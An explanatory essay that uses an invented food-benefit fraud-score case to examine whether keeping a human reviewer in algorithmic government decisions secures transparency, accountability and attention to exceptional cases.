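# Transparency and Personal Accountability as Reasons for Keeping Humans in Algorithmic Decisions

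## What it means to keep a person in an algorithmic decision

Governments use algorithms, computer procedures that turn data about people into scores, rankings, predictions or recommendations, when they decide who receives a benefit, who waits for trial in jail and which families a child-protection office investigates. An official usually still makes the formal decision, and software used this way is called a decision-support system. Whether this arrangement protects anyone depends on what the official actually does.

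Joan Pickard, a hospital cleaner, receives a monthly food benefit for herself and her son. In April she sends in her yearly renewal. Overnight the benefits agency's software computes a fraud score from her household size, income, deductions, rent, the size of her benefit against the maximum, and the time since the agency last approved it. Her score is 0.83, and anything above 0.70 triggers a warning. When a caseworker, Tom Weller, opens the claim the next morning, his screen shows "suspend payment and refer for investigation" beside a four-page file with the renewal form, a bank summary, a letter from the hospital and a letter from a school. The bank summary shows 1,400 dollars more than usual from her employer in March. Weller has thirty other files to finish before lunch, and he signs after less than a minute. The May payment stops, and the agency writes to tell Pickard that an officer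 has reviewed her claim. She appeals. Seven weeks later a second official reads the hospital's letter, learns that the extra money repaid her for a training course and does not count as income, and restores the benefit.

The inputs to the score come from *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of how US states might choose which food-benefit cases to check for payment errors. Its method ranks cases by predicted risk and checks the highest-risk cases first, though some of these may contain no error. An error is not necessarily fraud, since a claimant or a clerk may have typed a wrong figure.

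### Prediction, recommendation and decision

The 0.83 is a prediction of how likely an investigator would be to find fraud. "Suspend and refer" is a recommendation. Weller's signature is the decision, because without it the payment would have gone out.

Somebody has to choose the rule that turns a prediction into a recommendation. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (2021) points out that even a court that made bail decisions automatically from risk scores would need a threshold below which defendants go free. The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let *p* be the probability that a claim is fraudulent, *W* the harm of stopping an honest claimant's payment and *F* the harm of paying a fraudulent claim. Stopping the payment does less expected harm than making it when (1 − *p*)*W* < *pF*, that is, when *p* > *W*/(*W* + *F*). If the two harms are equal,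 the threshold is one half. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025), a paper in statistical decision theory, judges thresholds by the regret they could cause and also supports one half for equal losses if the prediction model is correctly specified.

An agency that considers cutting off an honest family nine times worse than paying a fraudulent claim would set the threshold at 0.9, and Pickard's score would then raise no warning. The invented agency's threshold of 0.70 implies that cutting off an honest family is only a little over twice as bad. Weller did not choose the threshold and may never have seen it, but it determined which words appeared on his screen.

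Some systems show only a score, without an explicit recommendation. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) therefore studies explicit recommendations to bail judges separately from the predictions behind them. But a score alone can still act as a recommendation. A doctor, for example, may read a high risk score as advice to order a test (*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, 2022). That paper models a decision-maker who faces an added penalty for going against the score, which grows as the score gives less support to the chosen action. Weller could easily face such a penalty. If he pays a claimant with a score of 0.83 who turns out to be a fraudster, his manager will ask why, whereas a wrongly suspended claimant may never complain.

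### Approving, monitoring and reviewing on appeal

Weller's agency keeps a human in the loop, meaning the software's output takes effect only after a person has approved, changed or rejected it. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) compare this person to a gate, since the process cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution. Suppose the agency changes one setting, so that every recommended suspension takes effect at midnight unless a supervisor cancels it. The supervisor is now "on" the loop, and Baum and Laux compare her to a switch, since the process runs without her but she can divert it. Both designs might use the same screen and staff, but inattention has opposite results. Pickard gets her money if Weller goes home early under the first design, but not if the supervisor goes home early under the second.

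A person can also monitor a system without reviewing individual claims. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines monitoring as the ongoing observation of a system's behaviour and outputs against benchmarks such as performance thresholds or legal standards, and intervening as anything from correcting one output to halting the process or retraining the system. A manager who notices that suspensions in one district have doubled within a week can have the model checked without opening Pickard's file. Her intervention may spare later claimants, but Pickard's payment has already stopped.

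Review on appeal starts after the decision has taken effect, and often only if the person affected asks for it. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026), which compares six systems in state and county welfare offices, grades appeals from 0 to 3. An appeal scores 0 if it is absent or merely formal, and 1 if it exists but leaves the burden and the costs with the recipient. It scores 2 if it is effective and suspends the sanction during the review, and 3 if the state also bears the costs of error. Pickard's appeal would score 1, because it worked but she had to start it herself and went seven weeks without the benefit.

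The phrase "human oversight" can refer to different positions among these, depending on the writer or law. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, uses it for human judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a specific prediction or decision, which is Weller's position. Baum and Laux reserve it for someone outside the process who is prepared and able to monitor it and step in. On their account, a person who clicks "approve" on every case without judging any is in the loop but does not oversee the process. One person can hold both roles, but Baum and Laux warn that someone who works within the process may lack the critical distance to oversee it.

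### Accountability and two senses of transparency

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the Dutch scholar of public administration Bovens, defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct to a forum. The forum must be able to question the actor and judge the answers, and the actor must face possible consequences. In Pickard's case, the actor might be Weller, his manager or the agency as a whole, and the forum might be the appeal official, a court or a parliamentary committee. The consequences can be informal, such as damaging publicity, and need not come from the forum itself. For example, an ombudsman, who investigates complaints against public bodies, often has no power to punish but can report to a parliament that has power over the minister.

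Binns (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, puts the affected person in the place of the forum. In his example, a bank's automated system refuses a customer a loan. The customer demands a justification, and the bank explains how the system works and why it suits the purpose. If the customer rejects the explanation, the bank may have to reprocess the application with a human agent or face some sanction. Binns finds this last step difficult because the two sides may disagree about what counts as a good reason. Pickard could accept that the score predicts well across thousands of claims and still deny that this justifies stopping her food money.

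Bovens distinguishes accountability from transparency, though the two are often treated as the same. An agency can publish a great deal without having to defend any of it before a particular forum. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi distinguish two senses of transparency in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017), an analysis of European data-protection law. In the first sense, people can know how the system works in general: the data it uses, its categories, its purpose and its expected consequences. In the second, a person can learn the reasons for the decision in his or her own case, such as which facts counted and how heavily. An agency can give the general explanation before or after a decision. It can ordinarily give the individual explanation only afterward, although people could in principle work out their own results in advance if the formula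 were simple and fully disclosed.

Each sense serves a different need. If the agency published its inputs, threshold and error rates, a researcher could ask whether a threshold of 0.70 is too low, but Pickard would still not know that a bank entry in March had raised her score. A letter telling her this would have let her point to the hospital's explanation at once.

Keeping a human in the loop complicates matters, because the reasons behind the decision may differ from the reasons behind the score. If Weller read the bank summary and thought the extra pay suspicious, he has a reason that a tribunal can examine and find mistaken. If he read only the recommendation, he can truthfully say only that he followed it. The tribunal can question him in either case, but in the second he can tell it very little about why Pickard lost her benefit.

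### How the person and the software can go wrong together

Automation bias is undue deference to an automated system. People show it when they ignore evidence against the system's output or don't look for any. *Automation*, the psychologist Skitka's report on experiments for NASA, divides the resulting mistakes into two types. A commission error occurs when people follow an automated directive without verifying it or despite evidence against it. Weller made one when he suspended the payment with the hospital's letter in front of him. An omission error occurs when people miss a problem because the automated aid failed to detect it. A school's letter in Pickard's file names a daughter who moved in with Pickard in January, so the household has three members and qualifies for a larger benefit. The software searches only for overpayments, so it raised no alert, and Weller, who used to check household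 size on every renewal, did not notice the change.

Accepting a wrong recommendation does not by itself show automation bias. If the hospital's letter had been missing and Weller had no other way to check the recommendation, accepting it would have been reasonable, even though the result would have been just as wrong.

Officials can also trust software too little. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) gave that name to choosing a human forecaster over a statistical model that forecasts better. An example would be a caseworker who sees a fraud score make one embarrassing mistake and disregards it from then on. This is algorithm aversion only if the score outperforms her, and if her own judgement is better, she is right to prefer it.

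In selective adherence, officials follow advice mainly when it fits what they already believe. Weller might act on a score of 0.83 when the claimant comes from a neighbourhood he associates with fraud, but look for an innocent explanation when someone from his own street has the same score. His overall rate of agreement with the software could still look ordinary.

An override is a human decision that departs from the algorithm's recommendation, and it may be right or wrong. Rubber-stamping means routinely approving outputs without examining the case. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications built on language models, distinguishes a reviewer's formal right to refuse, modify or replace an output from the work of questioning the evidence behind it. Weller had that right but did not question the evidence. His signature would look the same if he had spent twenty minutes on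 the file, so it does little to show whether he examined the case.

### The two justifications and the evidence that bears on them

There are two arguments for keeping Weller in the decision. The first is that a person can explain a decision and answer for it, which software cannot do. The second is that a person can see when a case does not fit the rule, such as when a repaid course fee looks like undeclared wages. Both arguments are weak if the official does not examine the case. *Humanwashing* (2026) criticises the use of "human in the loop" as a label that doesn't specify what the person does. The legal standard of meaningful human involvement requires a reviewer who has the authority, competence and information to change the outcome, and who uses them.

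No single method can establish whether officials meet that description. Laboratory experiments have the advantage that the researcher knows every correct answer. In one of Skitka's designs, eighty undergraduates, some with an automated aid and some without, responded to a hundred events during simulated flight tasks. The aid gave no prompt on six events and a wrong instruction on six others, but the students knew that the instruments were always accurate. The unaided group faced the same six unannounced events, so a difference in how many each group missed would come from the aid. Such a design cannot reproduce a caseworker's training, backlog or fear of a manager. Experiments that give invented files to serving officials capture the training and some of the habits, but the officials' answers don't affect real claimants.

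In a randomised trial on real claims, an agency randomly chooses which caseworkers see a score, so later differences in their decisions come from the score and not from the kind of claims they handle. The trial may still not show whether the decisions became better. Comparing officials with and without a score also does not show how the software would have done alone, and a comparison with the software alone bears most directly on whether the person adds anything.

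Administrative records cover far more cases and show how often officials override recommendations. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* uses the documented frequency of rejected recommendations to judge whether human oversight is nominal. This measure is sensible but ambiguous, since an override rate of two per cent could come from rubber-stamping or from careful officials who receive good advice. The records also often lack outcomes. An agency that investigates only high-scoring claims learns little about fraud among the claims it paid without investigation. Interviews can show how officials understand their task, though people have reasons to describe their own work favourably.

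Official inquiries can sometimes compel documents and testimony, which lets them trace a failure from the purchase of the software to the letter the claimant received. Because they begin after something has gone badly wrong, they are a poor guide to how often that happens. Surveys measure whom the public trusts and blames, but respondents usually judge from a short description. The sentence "an officer reviewed the claim" could describe either a careful reading of Pickard's file or what Weller did.

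## The argument that only a person can be held to account

In February 2017 a Twitter user posted a photograph of a page that the user said came from a 1979 internal IBM training course. It stated that a computer "can never be held accountable" and therefore "must never make a management decision". This is a short form of the argument that a person must decide because only a person can answer for the decision. The page's origin has not been confirmed. According to *A computer can never be held accountable* (Willison, 2025), someone found the page among their father's work papers, a flood destroyed it in 2019, and an IBM archivist searched several times without finding a copy. Bonderud's *AI decision-making*, on IBM's own website, attributes the line to a 1979 training manual but gives no further evidence.

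### The argument in steps

For decisions by public bodies, the argument runs as follows.

1. When a public decision seriously affects someone, somebody must answer for it.
2. Answering for a decision means giving reasons to someone who can judge them, and bearing consequences if the reasons are bad.
3. Software can do neither.
4. Therefore a person must make the decision.

One reason to require that somebody answer for a decision is deterrence. Johnson, in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making*, treats accountability as a social practice that constrains power. Officials who expect questions and sanctions have a reason not to abuse their position, and each time a forum calls one of them to account, the others take note. Psychologists have tested whether such expectations make people more careful. The other reason concerns what Joan Pickard is owed. If a flood had closed the benefits office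 for seven weeks, she would have lost the same money and had nobody to blame. But people bought the software, set its threshold and signed the suspension, and she can reasonably want one of them to admit the mistake, apologise and put it right.

The idea that software cannot answer for its decisions needs more care than it did in 1979. Johnson argues that algorithms cannot be actors in an accountability practice because they have no beliefs or obligations and cannot explain their behaviour, respond to interrogation or face consequences. A language model can now write a fluent paragraph on why Pickard's claim looks fraudulent and respond to follow-up questions. Imposing consequences is harder, because an agency can retrain a faulty program or switch it off, but this only protects later claimants and punishes nobody. Some philosophers have proposed treating AI systems as quasi-responsible or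 giving them legal personhood. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) reports much opposition to these proposals, partly because punishment is meaningless for something that cannot suffer.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. They establish that a person or an institution must answer for the decision, but not that a person must make it. A benefits director could let the software suspend payments on its own and answer for every suspension herself. In a 2017 statement that Johnson quotes, the Association for Computing Machinery similarly said that institutions should be responsible for the decisions of the algorithms they use, even if they cannot explain in detail how the algorithms work.

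The conclusion follows only if whoever answers for a decision must be the person who made it. To apply the argument to Tom Weller, we must also assume that he makes the decision, meaning that he can change the outcome and understands what he is approving. If that unstated assumption is false, his signature gives Pickard little more than someone to name in her complaint.

### Responsibility gaps

On a common view in moral philosophy, people are responsible for something only if they controlled the action that caused it and were in a position to know what they were doing. Trystan Goetze, in *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* on the Blog of the APA, uses these two conditions to explain why automated decisions are a problem for responsibility. If a system decides without anyone's approval, no person controls the individual decision, and if nobody can predict what it will decide, nobody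 meets the knowledge condition either.

Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a responsibility gap. As Lima and colleagues summarise his argument, operators, users and manufacturers have less control over a machine that keeps learning and adapting, and are less able to foresee what it will do, so nobody is a suitable person to hold responsible. Robert Sparrow's "Killer Robots" (2007) raised the same problem for autonomous weapons.

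Suppose the agency removes Weller from the process, and the software stops Pickard's payment on its own. The developer tested the model on past claims and found it accurate, and the agency bought it in good faith. Neither foresaw that a repaid course fee would look like wages. The model may even be the best that anyone could build, in which case some wrong suspensions were unavoidable despite its good overall record, and the agency did nothing wrong by choosing the model. Large organisations also face what philosophers call the problem of many hands. When dozens of people each contribute a little to a harm, it can be impossible to say who deserves the blame, and each can easily blame someone else.

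The gap may not be as deep as this. Employers repay expenses all the time, and a careful developer would have asked how the software would treat the money. According to Lima and colleagues, Johnson has argued that responsibility gaps result from human choices and not from the technology itself, because people choose to deploy systems they cannot control or understand. That seems right for a fraud score like Pickard's, which combines six known inputs. The responsible person is hard to identify there because the organisation is so large. Matthias himself told The Irish Times (2023) that societies had already sleepwalked into a responsibility gap much bigger than the one AI creates.

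Putting Weller back may not close the gap. He is the obvious person to question, but whether he meets the knowledge condition depends on how we describe what he did. He knew he was suspending a payment. To blame him for cutting off an honest claimant, we have to show that he could have known he was doing that. In April he could have, because the hospital's letter was in the file. If the letter had been missing and his screen had shown only a score and a recommendation, he would have been responsible for suspending the payment but not for cutting off an honest claimant.

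Weller is in a worse position when he disagrees with the software. Suppose he reads the file, thinks Pickard is probably honest, and then sees the score of 0.83. The score may reflect a pattern he has missed across thousands of claims, or it may rest on money that was never wages. Without the reasons behind the score, he cannot tell which, and he cannot justify choosing either view over the other. If he can use the advice only when he already agrees with it, there is little point in giving it to him. On this argument, a human in the loop closes the responsibility gap only if the software also supplies reasons: the facts behind the recommendation, whether each counted for or against suspension, and how heavily. Weller could then see that the March payment carried most of the weight, and check whether that fact was wrong, or right but less important than the score implied.

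This goes a little too far, because a good track record can also be a reason to defer. Let *a* be the probability that Weller judges such a claim correctly and *b* the probability that the software does, and suppose their mistakes are independent. When they disagree on a yes-or-no question, the probability that the software is right is *b*(1 − *a*) / (*b*(1 − *a*) + *a*(1 − *b*)). If Weller is right 70 per cent of the time and the software 90 per cent, the software is right in about 79 per cent of their disagreements, and he would do well to follow it. But then he could tell Pickard only that the software is usually right when it disagrees with him, which may be a good defence of his general policy but includes no fact about her.

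A responsibility gap may also be worth tolerating in some cases. When a self-driving car is about to hit something, there is no time to explain the situation to a passenger and hand over the wheel. If such cars crash far less often than human drivers, insisting on a person in the loop could lead to more deaths. A benefits agency seldom has to decide so quickly. Pickard's renewal, for example, could have waited a day.

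### Whether human reasons are any clearer

The argument so far depends on Weller being able to give his reasons. Suppose he tells the appeal official that the extra pay looked like a second job. That may be why he signed, or the explanation may have occurred to him only when she asked. He could sincerely believe it in either case.

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, review evidence that much human decision-making has its own transparency problems. They worry that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, perhaps because those critics overestimate how transparent people are. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out the reasoning in order to reject it. On this reasoning, opaque AI decision-makers are at least as transparent as human ones, so it is a mistake to be concerned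 that opaque AI should be more transparent.

The premise is plausible if transparency means access to the process that actually produced a decision. A developer can rerun a model without the March payment and see how the score changes, but nobody can rerun Weller's decision that way. The inference from this premise is weaker. If people and software are both opaque, we could ask for more transparency from both. There is also reason to ask more of software, because a caseworker's odd idea about course fees affects only the claims he handles, while the same error in a model affects every such claim in the state overnight. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a double standard, arguing that algorithms should be held to a higher standard than people in two kinds of situation.

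The comparison weakens the idea that people can reliably report why they decided as they did, but it does less to weaken the idea that they can justify their decisions. When an appeal official checks Weller's work, she asks whether his stated reason is a good one and whether the file supports it, not what he was actually thinking. She may also compare his reason with what he decided for other people in the same position.

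Perhaps software should face the same test. On this view, people need to know why a decision is correct, not how the software arrived at it. Many models rely on proxies, facts that tend to accompany the thing that matters. The time since the agency last approved a claim may help to predict fraud, but it has no bearing on whether Pickard is entitled to food benefit. Telling her that it raised her score would be transparent but would not help her. If the letter said that her March income was over the limit, she could dispute that, even if a separate program had written the sentence afterward.

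The obvious danger is that a justification can hide the real reason for a decision. Suppose a lender's software rejects a black applicant with a credit score of 680, citing a minimum of 720, but rejects similar white applicants only when their scores fall to 660. Either standard would be reasonable if the lender applied it to everyone, and a banker who sees one file at a time might agree with each decision. Those who prefer justification to transparency reply that regular audits can catch the inconsistency by comparing the stated reasons across many applicants, and that a fully transparent model would need audits too. Both points are right, but an auditor who can also see which inputs moved the score has a better idea of where to look. A program that writes persuasive justifications also makes it easier for a human in the loop to skip the work of judging, since Weller could copy its paragraph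 into the file and defend it before a tribunal without ever having considered the claim.

A justification also has to appeal to something that both sides accept, which Binns sees as a problem. If the agency's own standards determine whether its explanation is adequate, accountability becomes an empty formality. But if the claimant's standards decide, even an accurate and ethically responsible system can be rejected because someone with unusual views objects to it. Binns tries to solve this with public reason, the idea from political philosophy that people who exercise power over others must justify it by principles that every reasonable person could accept. "Your income was over the legal limit" passes this test more easily than "people with payments like yours often turn out to be fraudsters", since reasonable people disagree about whether a correlation is a fair ground for treating someone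 worse. The test applies to complainants too. A tenant who used to get preferential treatment because of his religion has no valid complaint when a landlord's new scoring system ends it.

Binns leaves the exact content of these shared principles open, so public reason will not settle every dispute, but it does offer a way to deal with very opaque models. If an agency can say only that a neural network produced the result, the public may decide that its justification fails by default. Binns adds that a system's goals sometimes matter more than its inner workings. A director who chose the goal and the threshold can defend them, while Weller, who chose neither, would be guessing at the reasons. The demand for reasons therefore supports having people in the agency who can justify the system, but it does not by itself show that one of them must review each score before it affects a payment.

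### Blame without control

Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who is blamed for the failure of an automated system they had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator can likewise absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

Weller fits the description closely. If a newspaper asks why a hospital cleaner lost her food benefit, the agency can truthfully reply that an officer reviewed the claim. He had the authority to reject the recommendation, but reading his thirty other files at ten minutes each would have taken five hours, and he had one morning. He is partly at fault, since the letter was in front of him. But he stands to take most of the blame for an outcome he only partly controlled, and discussing his carelessness diverts attention from the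 threshold and the workload.

Defenders of human review can answer that reviewers should be given more control rather than removed. Weller would deserve the blame he got if he had been given fewer files, a screen that showed the reasons for each flag, and a manager who tolerated disagreement. This is a fair answer, but if the agency bought the software to save staff time, spending ten minutes on every flagged file may use up the saving. The agency then has a motive to keep the reviewer but cut the time spent on each file, which is close to Green's worry about policies that require human oversight.

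Explanations can also shift blame without giving anyone more control, as Lima and colleagues argue about software that explains its outputs after the fact. People judge blame partly by the reasons behind an act, so a program that displays reasons can look like an agent that acted on them, and may attract blame that belongs to its developers. Explanations may also shift responsibility onto the person affected. Suppose the agency's letter had told Pickard that her payment would have continued if her March income had been 1,400 dollars lower. Researchers recommend such counterfactual explanations because they are supposed to give people some control over automated decisions, and this one suggests that she could have avoided the suspension. But to do so she would have had to turn down money that her employer owed her. Lima and colleagues say less about officials who use the software, but they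 note that responsibility may shift from designers to users because users are closer to the harmful decision.

Their case is mostly conceptual. It draws on theories of blame and on experiments in which people blamed machines for harm, but they do not claim that an explanation alone makes software seem blameworthy. They recommend models simple enough for people to follow from the start over opaque models with explanations added later. The argument does not imply that agencies should tell people less. Besides the sentence about her March income, Pickard would have needed to know who chose the rule and who could correct it.

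### Decisions taken before the review

Johnson expects accountability for algorithms to resemble accountability for a bridge collapse more than the accountability of a political leader. In Johnson's example, a beam has failed, and investigators look beyond the person on duty. They ask whether the beam was flawed, whether the engineers specified the wrong dimensions, whether the contractor installed it properly, and who was supposed to keep excessive weight off the bridge. Each question involves a different professional standard and leads to a different person.

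An investigator in Pickard's case would want to know who let the software treat every payment from an employer as wages, who chose 0.70, and who decided that it should search only for overpayments. None of these people was present when Weller signed. Ji (2026) argues more generally, in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, that authority often begins before any final decision, when a system's designers represent need as a predicted cost, or opportunity as an eligibility threshold.

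Using predicted cost to measure need did harm in American health care. Obermeyer and colleagues showed in 2019 that an algorithm that allocated resources to patients used expected medical spending as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same spending, so the algorithm underestimated their need. A clinician who checked that each patient's predicted cost was accurate would have found nothing wrong. Ji also objects that debates about oversight concentrate on the operator's judgement, when it also matters whether the person subject to the decision can question and reshape it.

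*Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* (Santoro, 2026) uses the term "oversight fallacy" for attaching accountability to visible outcomes when the real discretion lies earlier, in design and authorisation. Santoro imagines a city that buys one platform to coordinate traffic, energy, sanitation, public safety and budgets, and later lets it set its own intermediate objectives. Investment shifts toward neighbourhoods that already perform well. Police patrols increase where the records show more incidents, and the extra patrols then record even more. No single decision is clearly wrong and the system works as designed, but no official can fully explain how it traded one goal against another. Residents complain to elected officials long after the design has fixed the priorities.

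Santoro separates administrative errors, such as poor calibration or badly chosen data, from political errors about which values and communities come first. Pickard's case involves both. Counting a repaid course fee as income was an administrative error, and Weller could have corrected it, but only in Pickard's case. The threshold was a political choice, because it implied a judgement about how bad it is to cut off an honest family. The decision to search for overpayments and ignore underpayments was also political, and Weller could do nothing about either choice.

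Santoro argues that human review preserved accountability when software only flagged and ranked cases for officials, but fails now that systems optimise and act continuously. This contrast seems too sharp. Pickard's agency uses the older sort of software, and much of what went wrong there was still decided before Weller started work. Santoro's remedy would help there too. He wants governments to set rules in advance for what a system may optimise, which data it may use, when it may act alone, and when someone must review it or shut it down. The threshold would then have an author who could defend it in public. But even a well-chosen threshold produces some wrong suspensions, and someone has to read the files to find them.

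### Answering for a decision without being at fault

If fault is this hard to locate, perhaps accountability should not depend on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that the concept of moral responsibility overlaps with others, including liability, blameworthiness and the responsibility that comes with a role. A ship's captain may have to answer for a grounding that happened while she was asleep. The manufacturer of a hazardous material may have to pay for the harm it causes even if the company did nothing wrong. Goetze recalls Helen Nissenbaum's proposal in the 1990s to hold software developers to the same kind of strict liability.

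Goetze thinks that legal liability is only part of the solution, and compares the makers of computer systems to parents. Parents cannot fully control their children or always predict what they will do. Yet if a child breaks a neighbour's window, the neighbour expects the parents to apologise, explain and clean up. Goetze calls the relationship behind this duty moral entanglement, and says it also connects computer systems with the people who build and deploy them. These people should explain the system's decisions, apologise for its mistakes and do what they can to fix them. If nobody can explain the system, they should replace it.

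Organisations can write such duties into their own rules. *Responsibility and Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* distinguishes ordinary praise and blame from accountability frameworks, in which an organisation uses rules to encourage some behaviour and penalise other behaviour. It argues that these frameworks can bring moral benefits that ordinary praise and blame cannot. Pickard's agency, for example, could appoint a director who answers for every suspension, whether or not she did anything wrong.

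That would satisfy the demand that somebody answer, but the person who answers would no longer have to be the one who decides. The director can answer for an automatic suspension just as she can for one that Weller signed. If a computer cannot answer for its outputs, it follows only that a person or institution must answer for them, which does not establish the conclusion on the IBM page. The case for having someone examine each claim needs other reasons, such as what that person might notice in the file, or the value to Pickard of a decision by someone who has considered her circumstances.

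Accountability by role can also be an empty formality. Johnson recalls Richard Nixon's remark that he was responsible for the Watergate break-in but not to blame, which let him go through the ritual of accountability while playing down the significance of what he had done. A director who expresses regret without consequences for herself or her budget has little reason to change the software. Her answer is worth more if the agency must then pay Pickard what it owes, correct the treatment of course fees and reopen other claims that it suspended for the same reason. Even then, a director who has never seen the file can explain why the system exists but not why Weller left the hospital's letter unread.

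Even if the director answers for outcomes, the reviewer still answers for his own conduct. Weller should be able to tell the appeal official which documents he read, how he interpreted the March payment and why he accepted the recommendation. If he could not judge the claim, he should have said so and passed it on. If he keeps seeing the same mistake, he should report it. In return, the agency has to give him enough time, the reasons behind the score and the authority to disagree. It also needs to keep records, which Lima and colleagues want to cover the whole process, from the decision to commission a system to any later investigation. A rule that penalised Weller for every bad outcome would turn him back into a crumple zone. It might also teach him to follow the system's recommendations, since he could always cite them in his defence.

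How much Weller is at fault depends on his working conditions. If he had ten minutes for Pickard's file and did not open the hospital's letter, the fault is largely his. If he had less than a minute, he still has to admit that he did not read it, but the appeal official should also question whoever set the workload. If Weller has told his manager that he cannot read thirty files in a morning and the manager keeps the quota, the manager is responsible the next time a letter goes unread.

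## The argument that people see what rules miss

Even if a director answers for every suspension, the agency may still need someone to read the files, because a file can contain a fact that the software ignores. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, retells an example from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. An Arkansas woman named Catherine Taylor failed an automated background check and so could not get federal housing assistance. Nobody discovered the error until one conscientious person looked into it. Huq takes her case seriously but still argues against a general right to a human decision. One corrected error does not show how many other errors reviewers miss, or how many correct decisions they replace with wrong ones.

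### Rules, standards and discretion

A rule specifies in advance which facts matter and what follows from them, while a standard sets an aim and leaves an official to judge how it applies. "No benefit above a monthly income of 2,000 dollars" is a rule, and "benefit for households that cannot afford enough food" is a standard. Green explains that rules make decisions consistent and predictable, whereas standards leave room for the circumstances of a case. Under the rule, Joan Pickard can work out at home whether she qualifies, but a family one dollar over the limit gets nothing, even if a medical bill took half its income that month. Under the standard, a caseworker could help that family, but he could also turn away another family because he dislikes them.

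In 1969, the political scientist Michael Lipsky introduced the term "street-level bureaucrats" for officials such as caseworkers, judges and police officers, who use discretion in applying policy to individuals. Scholars of politics mostly studied elected officials at the time, and Lipsky argued that much of the real power lay with the people who turn policies into actions. *Street–Level Algorithms* (Alkhatib and Bernstein, 2019) gives everyday examples. Police officers who never ticket drivers just over the speed limit have in effect raised it, and an instructor who waives a course requirement for any student who asks is in effect abolishing it for those students.

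Lipsky saw an "essential paradox" in this work, because officials must treat everyone equally by following rules but must also respond to each person, which sometimes means departing from the rules. They cannot escape it by following their instructions more closely. Zacka (2018), who did eight months of fieldwork in an anti-poverty agency in the north-eastern United States, writes that the directives such officials receive are often vague, ambiguous and conflicting. If the agency tells Tom Weller both to stop fraud quickly and to make sure no eligible family goes hungry, he has to decide which aim comes first when a file is unclear.

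### The broken leg

In his 1954 book on clinical and statistical prediction, the psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example of a fact that defeats a good prediction. An equation gives a probability of 0.9 that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. We then learn from his doctor that the professor has just broken his leg. No sensible person would stick to the equation, however well it had worked for other people. It has no term for broken legs because they were too rare to matter in the data used to build it.

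Meehl did not oppose the use of equations. About twenty studies had by then compared statistical prediction with clinicians' informal judgement, and the statistical method did as well or better in every one. A broken leg is an unusual kind of fact because anyone can verify it and it almost certainly rules out a trip to the cinema. If the professor had only sounded tired on the telephone, the equation would probably still have been more reliable than a person's judgement.

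The hospital's letter in Pickard's file was like the broken leg, because Weller could have confirmed it with one call and it removed the reason for suspecting her. A feeling that she was honest, based on her neat handwriting, would have been more like the tired voice. A caseworker who overrides the software for both kinds of reason will do some good by acting on evidence like the letter and probably some harm by acting on impressions like the one from the handwriting.

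Alkhatib and Bernstein explain why software has trouble with such cases. An official can recognise that a case is unfamiliar, think about what the policy is for, and redraw the line between yes and no before deciding. A trained classifier applies the line it already has, sometimes with great confidence. Its developers can move the line only after the decision, and often only after someone has complained, so the correction may help later claimants but comes too late for the current one.

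Their example is Facebook's ban on nudity. In 2008, mothers protested after the company acted against their breastfeeding photographs. Facebook made an exception for breastfeeding, and its moderators soon had to decide whether the exception covered pictures in which the baby was not feeding, or in which an older child or an adult was at the breast. They debated the reasons for the exception and worked out an answer as each kind of picture appeared. An algorithm trained to detect nudity simply sorts such pictures according to its training.

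Officials do not always do what this argument says they can. Weller, for example, did not stop to think about the March payment. An agency can also turn a familiar exception into a rule. If it added a field for repaid expenses, the software would handle the next course fee correctly, and people would be needed only for exceptions nobody had foreseen.

### Deciding which facts matter

Some exceptions are hard to turn into a field on a form. Suppose a claimant misses her renewal deadline because she spent the week in hospital, and the agency adds hospital stays to its list of accepted excuses. The next claimant is late because her sister locked her out of the flat with her papers inside. The list doesn't cover this, so an official has to decide whether it is the kind of problem that should excuse a late renewal.

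Binns (2019) discusses the ideal behind this argument, which he calls individual justice, in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*. It holds that officials should assess people on their own qualities and circumstances, not by generalising about the groups they belong to. Aristotle similarly said that human behaviour is among the things nobody can speak about correctly in general terms. German lawyers call the ideal *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit*, justice in the particular case.

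Machine-learning researchers have a measure with a similar name, individual fairness, which requires a model to treat similar people similarly. Somebody must first define similarity by choosing which features count and how much. Everyone with the same features then gets the same result. Two hospital cleaners with identical rent, household size and recorded income would get identical fraud scores, even if one had been reimbursed for a course and the other was hiding a second job. Binns concludes that an individually fair model still treats people as members of groups, although the groups are very small. Adding inputs would make the groups smaller, but the model would still base each person's result on what happened to others with the same features.

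The argument for a human judge rests partly on software having too few facts, but someone also has to decide which facts matter in a case, and may need to consider a kind of fact or a line of reasoning that nobody listed beforehand. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve individual justice. Solove and Matsumi (2024) add that automated decisions often rely too much on what can be counted, and that leaving out the rest changes the nature of the decision.

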